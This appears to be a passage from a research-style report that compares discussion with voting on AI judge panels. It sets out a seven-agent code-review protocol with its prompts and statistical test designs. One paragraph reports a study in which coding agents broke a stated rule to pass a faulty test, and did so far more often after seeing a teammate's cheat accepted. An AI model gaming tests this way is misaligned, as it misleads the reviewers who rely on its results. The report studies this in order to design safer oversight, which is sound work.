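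These are the results for two of the models after up to ten rounds, compared with a majority vote without discussion:

| Test | Gemini 2.0 Flash, vote | Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussion | Llama-3.1-8B, vote | Llama-3.1-8B, discussion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIG-Bench | 81.5% | 82.3% | 81.8% | 74.0% |
| JudgeBench | 66.1% | 68.1% | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| LLMBar | 77.8% | 81.8% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 74.3% | 53.9% | 55.3% |

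Across all the models and tests, discussion beat voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one, though many of the differences were small. Hu and colleagues also prove that discussion should beat a vote, but their proof assumes that at least one judge starts with the right line of reasoning. It also assumes that the judges' replies are independent once they share an interpretation of the task, which is not true of judges that copy one another.

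The judges' verdicts could be stable but wrong. On JudgeBench, most panels soon had either seven correct judges or none. The Gemini panels met the stopping rule after six rounds with 67.7% accuracy, so they had settled on a wrong verdict for about a third of the questions. By then, a correct minority had usually either won over the whole panel or disappeared. The rule counts correct judges, so it needs an answer key. A designer can use it on test questions to choose a number of rounds, but can't use it to tell whether the verdict on a new question is reliable.

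AI judges may also copy bad behavior from one another when they see it accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These agents were writing code, not judging debates, but judges on a panel could similarly copy one another's bad verdicts if they see which earlier verdicts passed review. The program should keep those review results out of the judges' prompts, and overseers should check a random sample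 of unanimous verdicts themselves.

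## A complete protocol, worked through and tested

In the protocol below, seven AI agents running on models from several developers review whether a code change is safe to merge. An ordinary program sends every message, stores every reply and counts the votes. No message gives an agent a persona, because *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small models and found that personas lowered the accuracy of debating teams.

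### The steps and their messages

1. Blind judgement. Each agent receives the issue, the full change and the surrounding code. It reads: "Decide alone whether this change is safe to merge. Answer merge, do not merge or uncertain. Give the probability that the change is faulty and your strongest evidence." The program stores every reply permanently.
2. Outside check. The program runs the project's tests before and after the change, along with one new test that a separate agent writes from the issue. The reviewers read: "These are the inputs we tested and the results. The tests cover nothing else." If all seven blind votes agree and the tests don't contradict them, the review ends here, except for a random sample that a person rechecks.
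3. Evidence exchange without a tally. Each agent reads: "Post up to two facts about the code that another reviewer could check. Do not give a verdict." The program removes names, shuffles the posts and sends them to everyone with a second request: "Check these claims and report what you find. Do not give a verdict."
4. Paired dissenters. The program picks two agents from each side of the blind vote, so that both sides get the same space. They read: "Another reviewer reached your verdict. Exchange one note each, then write a joint case of up to 200 words and propose one test that could settle the matter." The program runs both tests. A lone dissenter writes alone.
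5. Simultaneous anonymous vote. Every agent sees its own blind reply, the two cases in random order and the test results. It reads: "Vote merge, do not merge or uncertain. Answer the main point of the case you reject. If your verdict has changed, name the fact that changed it."
6. Private exit poll. In a separate call without the tally, each agent reads: "No other reviewer will see this reply. What would you decide alone, and why?"
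7. Escalation. The program merges the change only if at least five agents vote to merge, every failed test has an explanation and no private answer contradicts a vote to merge. Otherwise a person receives the blind votes, both cases and the test results. The agents receive no further message.

The next table marks the support for each step. "Jury" includes experiments on other human groups.

| Step | Support | Main weakness |
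|---|---|---|
| Blind judgement | Jury and AI | People who form an early view may distort later evidence. |
| Outside check | AI only | Tests that a model writes are often poor. |
| Evidence exchange without a tally | Jury and AI | AI experiments tested sharing facts and hiding votes separately. |
| Paired dissenters | Jury only | AI agents often don't benefit from an ally. |
| Simultaneous anonymous vote | Jury and AI for voting at once; AI only for hiding names | Studies of secret jury ballots conflict. |
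| Private exit poll | Jury and AI | It finds hidden dissent, but may not improve decisions. |
| Escalation | Reasoning alone | Dissent often signals an error, but nobody has tested these rules. |

### Why the messages ask for what they do

The first message asks for evidence but not for a repair. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short pieces of code. They wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct code when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also explained it, and 16.0% when they added a fix. After Farrag corrected errors in the answer key, the rate fell to 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% when the models added a fix. This protocol still requires an explanation, despite some extra false alarms, because the later steps need something to check. The "uncertain" option comes from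 *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing changes to a mathematical library.

The protocol attaches a warning to test results because a passing test can be weak evidence that a change is sound. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote tests for code changes, and the researchers kept only the tests that failed on the old code. Changes that failed such a test were faulty 82% of the time, and changes that passed were sound only 30% of the time. But about 74% of all the changes were faulty, so neither result added much information. In a project where most changes are sound, a failed test of this kind would be a false alarm far more often. The protocol therefore lets agents explain a failure instead of rejecting the change automatically.

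GPT-4.1 classified all 122 changes correctly when it had the results of the project's official tests. When its evidence was organized but unchecked, it caught 69% of the faulty changes but also rejected 62% of the sound ones. Running the tests on the old code also matters, because Guo and colleagues saw a reviewer reject four of five correct changes over an error that the changes hadn't caused.

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for hiding the tally and the names. It changed one feature at a time on a panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when agents couldn't see earlier votes and 67.8% when they could. Naming the model behind each answer raised the share of ties from 14.1% to 23.2%, as more agents voted for themselves. These figures don't measure how often the agents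 were right.

Pairing is the most doubtful step. In Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments of 1951, people followed a false majority about 32% of the time when they faced it alone and 5.5% when one other person dissented. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) repeated the comparison with twelve models and found that an ally made almost no difference on average (13.3% without one, 14.1% with one). Larger models conformed slightly less with an ally, while five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters conformed more. Pairing stays in the protocol mainly because two agents may combine what they know, which could help even if having an ally doesn't reduce conformity.

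A dissenter's ally can also switch sides. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that when a participant's partner in Asch's experiment joined the majority halfway through, the error rate rose to 28.5%. In the protocol, neither dissenter can see before voting whether the other has switched.

### One case, two outcomes

Guo and colleagues describe a real code change by a GPT-5.4 coding agent that makes a good test case. Django, a toolkit for building websites, has a database filter that should accept only True and False. The agent added a line that rejects anything "not in (True, False)", along with a test. But in Python the number 1 equals True, so the filter still accepted 1 and the change failed the project's official test.

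Suppose the panel reviews this change. The votes, replies and extra tests that follow are invented. In the blind round, five agents vote to merge and two vote against. One dissenter suspects that the new line compares values too loosely. The other has noticed that the change's own test uses only text inputs. Neither has found an input that breaks the change.

In a plain panel debate, the first dissenter reads five approvals, each citing the passing test, and switches to approval. The second dissenter switches a round later, and the panel unanimously merges the faulty change.

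Under the full protocol, the outside check tries the word "yes". The test passes, and the agents learn from the message that it covers only text. During the exchange, the dissenters post that the new line tests for equality and that no test uses a number. When the program pairs the dissenters, they combine these facts and propose testing the number 1, and the filter accepts the proposal.

| Stage | Full protocol | Show answers and revise |
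|---|---|---|
| Blind votes | 5 merge, 2 do not | 5 merge, 2 do not |
| New information | Two checkable facts, then a failed test | Five approvals and two vague objections |
| Next vote | 1 merge, 6 do not | 6 merge, 1 does not |
| Last vote | No further vote | 7 merge |
| Result | A person receives the input that fails | The project gets the faulty code |

The outcomes part before the second vote, when the dissenters turn a half-formed doubt into a test instead of learning that they are outnumbered.

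That success depended on the pair happening to choose the right input. If they had tried the number 2, the filter would have correctly rejected it. The five agents might then have kept their votes, and the protocol could have merged the same fault because there was no failed test to explain. Two mistaken dissenters could also propose a test that requires something the issue doesn't, and a person would then have to spend time on a sound change.

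### Comparing protocols at equal cost

When the vote is split, the protocol uses 42 model calls: 7 for the blind round, 1 to write a test, 14 for the exchange, 6 for the pairs, 7 for the vote and 7 for the exit poll. A fair test would spend the same amount on simpler methods:

- The best single agent, with a larger allowance for reasoning.
- A majority vote on 42 blind answers, six from each model.
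- A plain debate among the same seven agents, with a blind round and five rounds of revision.

Two methods can make the same number of calls but process different amounts of text. Ferreira and colleagues compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote on nine independent answers. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as much in total because agents kept rereading one another's replies. Across four tasks, debate averaged 84.4%, voting 84.8%, and a single answer 80.4%. If the researchers had compared debate only with a single answer, they would have attributed to discussion a gain that came from the extra answers.

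Other comparisons have had different results. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o agents scored 87.9% with debate and 86.7% with a majority vote. Both methods used ten calls, but the test didn't match the amount of text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent usually matched or beat a group when both had the same allowance for reasoning, so the single-agent baseline needs a generous allowance.

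The budget should be the average number of calls per question, since unanimous panels stop after eight. The comparison should also include a two-round debate. Longer debates often did worse in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, so a baseline that uses the whole budget on extra rounds could be too easy to beat.

### Finding out which step helps

If the full protocol beats a plain debate, the designer still won't know which step caused the improvement. The simplest way to find out is to remove one feature at a time. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) offers a useful template. It kept the models, prompts and questions the same across protocols and changed only what agents could see and when they spoke.

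A factorial design tests several features at once by trying every combination. Three features, such as the outside check, pairing and the hidden tally, make eight versions. Running 34 cases on each version takes 272 cases, with each feature present in 136 and absent in 136. Removing one feature at a time would take four versions with 136 cases each, or 544 in total, to make comparisons between groups of the same size. The factorial design also shows whether one feature's effect depends on another feature, though detecting this interaction takes about four times as many cases as detecting an average effect of the same size.

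The test needs questions with known answers, and both natural and planted correct minorities. The natural ones show how often the problem arises, while planting others supplies more cases with little effort. One way to plant them without writing a script is to run each model several times on the same change, then assemble a panel from two of the correct replies and five of the wrong ones. Another is to outnumber a strong model with weaker ones, as Xu and colleagues did.

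Survival rates are useful only for comparing protocols with discussion, because in a blind vote nobody can change an answer, so every correct minority survives but is outvoted. A surviving dissenter should also still name the real fault. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) applies a similar standard to security reviews, where a reviewer who blocks a change has to identify the actual vulnerability.

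### How many cases the test needs

Suppose 20% of correct minorities survive a plain debate, and a designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms and different cases for each protocol, the number of correct minorities needed per protocol is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.20(0.80)+0.35(0.65)]}{(0.35-0.20)^2}\approx 135$$

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two results vary by chance.

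If one question in ten produces a correct minority, each protocol needs about 1,350 questions. That rate is plausible, since He et al. found a correct minority on 175 of 1,754 questions after debate. But only 16 of the 291 programs that Shu tracked had a correct minority in the blind round. At that rate, each protocol would need about 2,450 questions.

A paired design runs both protocols on the same cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the variation that the two protocols share:

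$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[0.3875-2\rho\sqrt{0.16\times0.2275}\right]}{(0.15)^2}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two results on the same case. It is high when the same minorities tend to survive under both protocols.

| Correlation | Shared cases needed | Questions, if one in ten has a correct minority |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 135 | 1,350 |
| 0.25 | 102 | 1,020 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 690 |

Even with no correlation, pairing halves the number of different questions needed, because both protocols use the same 1,350. At a correlation of 0.5, about 17 of every 100 minorities survive under both protocols, 18 only under the new one and 3 only under the old one. The comparison depends on those last two groups, which would contain only about 15 of the 69 cases. With so few, the formula is approximate, so a designer should check it by simulation and add a margin. A pilot can provide an estimate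 of the correlation. Kotawala also warns that shortcuts that count the variation in only one protocol's results give about half the right number, which here would be 34 cases instead of 69.

Both protocols should start from the same stored blind answers, as Shu's did. Otherwise a question may have a correct minority under one protocol and not under the other. Sharing the blind round also saves money. The designer can run it on all 690 questions, then run both discussions on the 69 questions with a correct minority and a random sample of the rest. The designer needs the sample to find out how often the new protocol turns right decisions into wrong ones.

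Several things can increase the number of cases needed. Comparing four protocols with each other takes six tests, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found a 19% chance of at least one false alarm without a correction. Dividing the 5% false-alarm limit by six raises the requirement from 135 cases per protocol to about 209. Near-duplicate cases also provide less information than distinct ones. Farrag found that 533 pairs of programs in one benchmark came from 91 distinct tasks.

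Overall accuracy is harder to measure than survival. If survival rises by 15 points on a tenth of the questions, and every extra survivor wins, accuracy rises by 1.5 points. Detecting that gain would take about 1,740 questions answered under both protocols, if the final answers differed on 5% of them.

A small test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) found that AI review changed no test outcomes on 12 issues, but states that this doesn't show the code was equivalent before and after review. If review changed the outcome on one issue in ten, a test of 12 issues would still find no change 28% of the time.

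### How the test can mislead

A test of this size can still give the wrong answer. Each of these problems leaves a visible sign:

- Formatting failures remove contested cases. The sign is that the number of scored questions falls from round to round, and the missing ones had closer blind votes, as happened in Shu's experiment. Long transcripts can cause the same trouble by overflowing the amount of text a model can read. When Ferreira and colleagues fixed this, a 1.8-point deficit for debate disappeared. Empty or cut-off replies in late rounds give it away. Every question should stay in the count, with unreadable answers scored as failures.
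- The answer key is wrong. The sign is a dissenter who names a specific input that breaks supposedly correct code. Farrag examined 135 such programs that at least one reviewer had rejected and found new faults in 39. In 29 of those, a reviewer had already named the fault. The benchmark's original software had also loaded some tests without ever running them, so 252 faulty programs passed. Someone who doesn't know which protocol produced each verdict should recheck disputed answers, along with a sample that nobody disputed.
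- The designer tunes thresholds on the test data. The sign is a gain that shrinks on new questions, or when one threshold has to work everywhere, as happened with He and colleagues' classifier. Guo and colleagues made their choices on 32 code changes, froze them and ran the final test once.
- Planted dissenters behave unlike real ones. The sign is that planted and natural minorities survive at very different rates, or that planted agents repeat their instructions instead of discussing the code. The planted majority matters too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models conformed readily to answers close to their own and hardly at all to distant ones. An implausible wrong majority would make any protocol look protective. Results for planted and natural cases should therefore stay separate.
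- The test counts stubbornness as success. The sign is that wrong minorities survive more often too, while accuracy stays flat and more cases go to a person. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes this trade-off: measures that help agents resist bad answers also make them less open to good ones. If survival rises from 20% to 35% for right and wrong minorities alike, the protocol has made agents harder to move without making them better at telling who is right.
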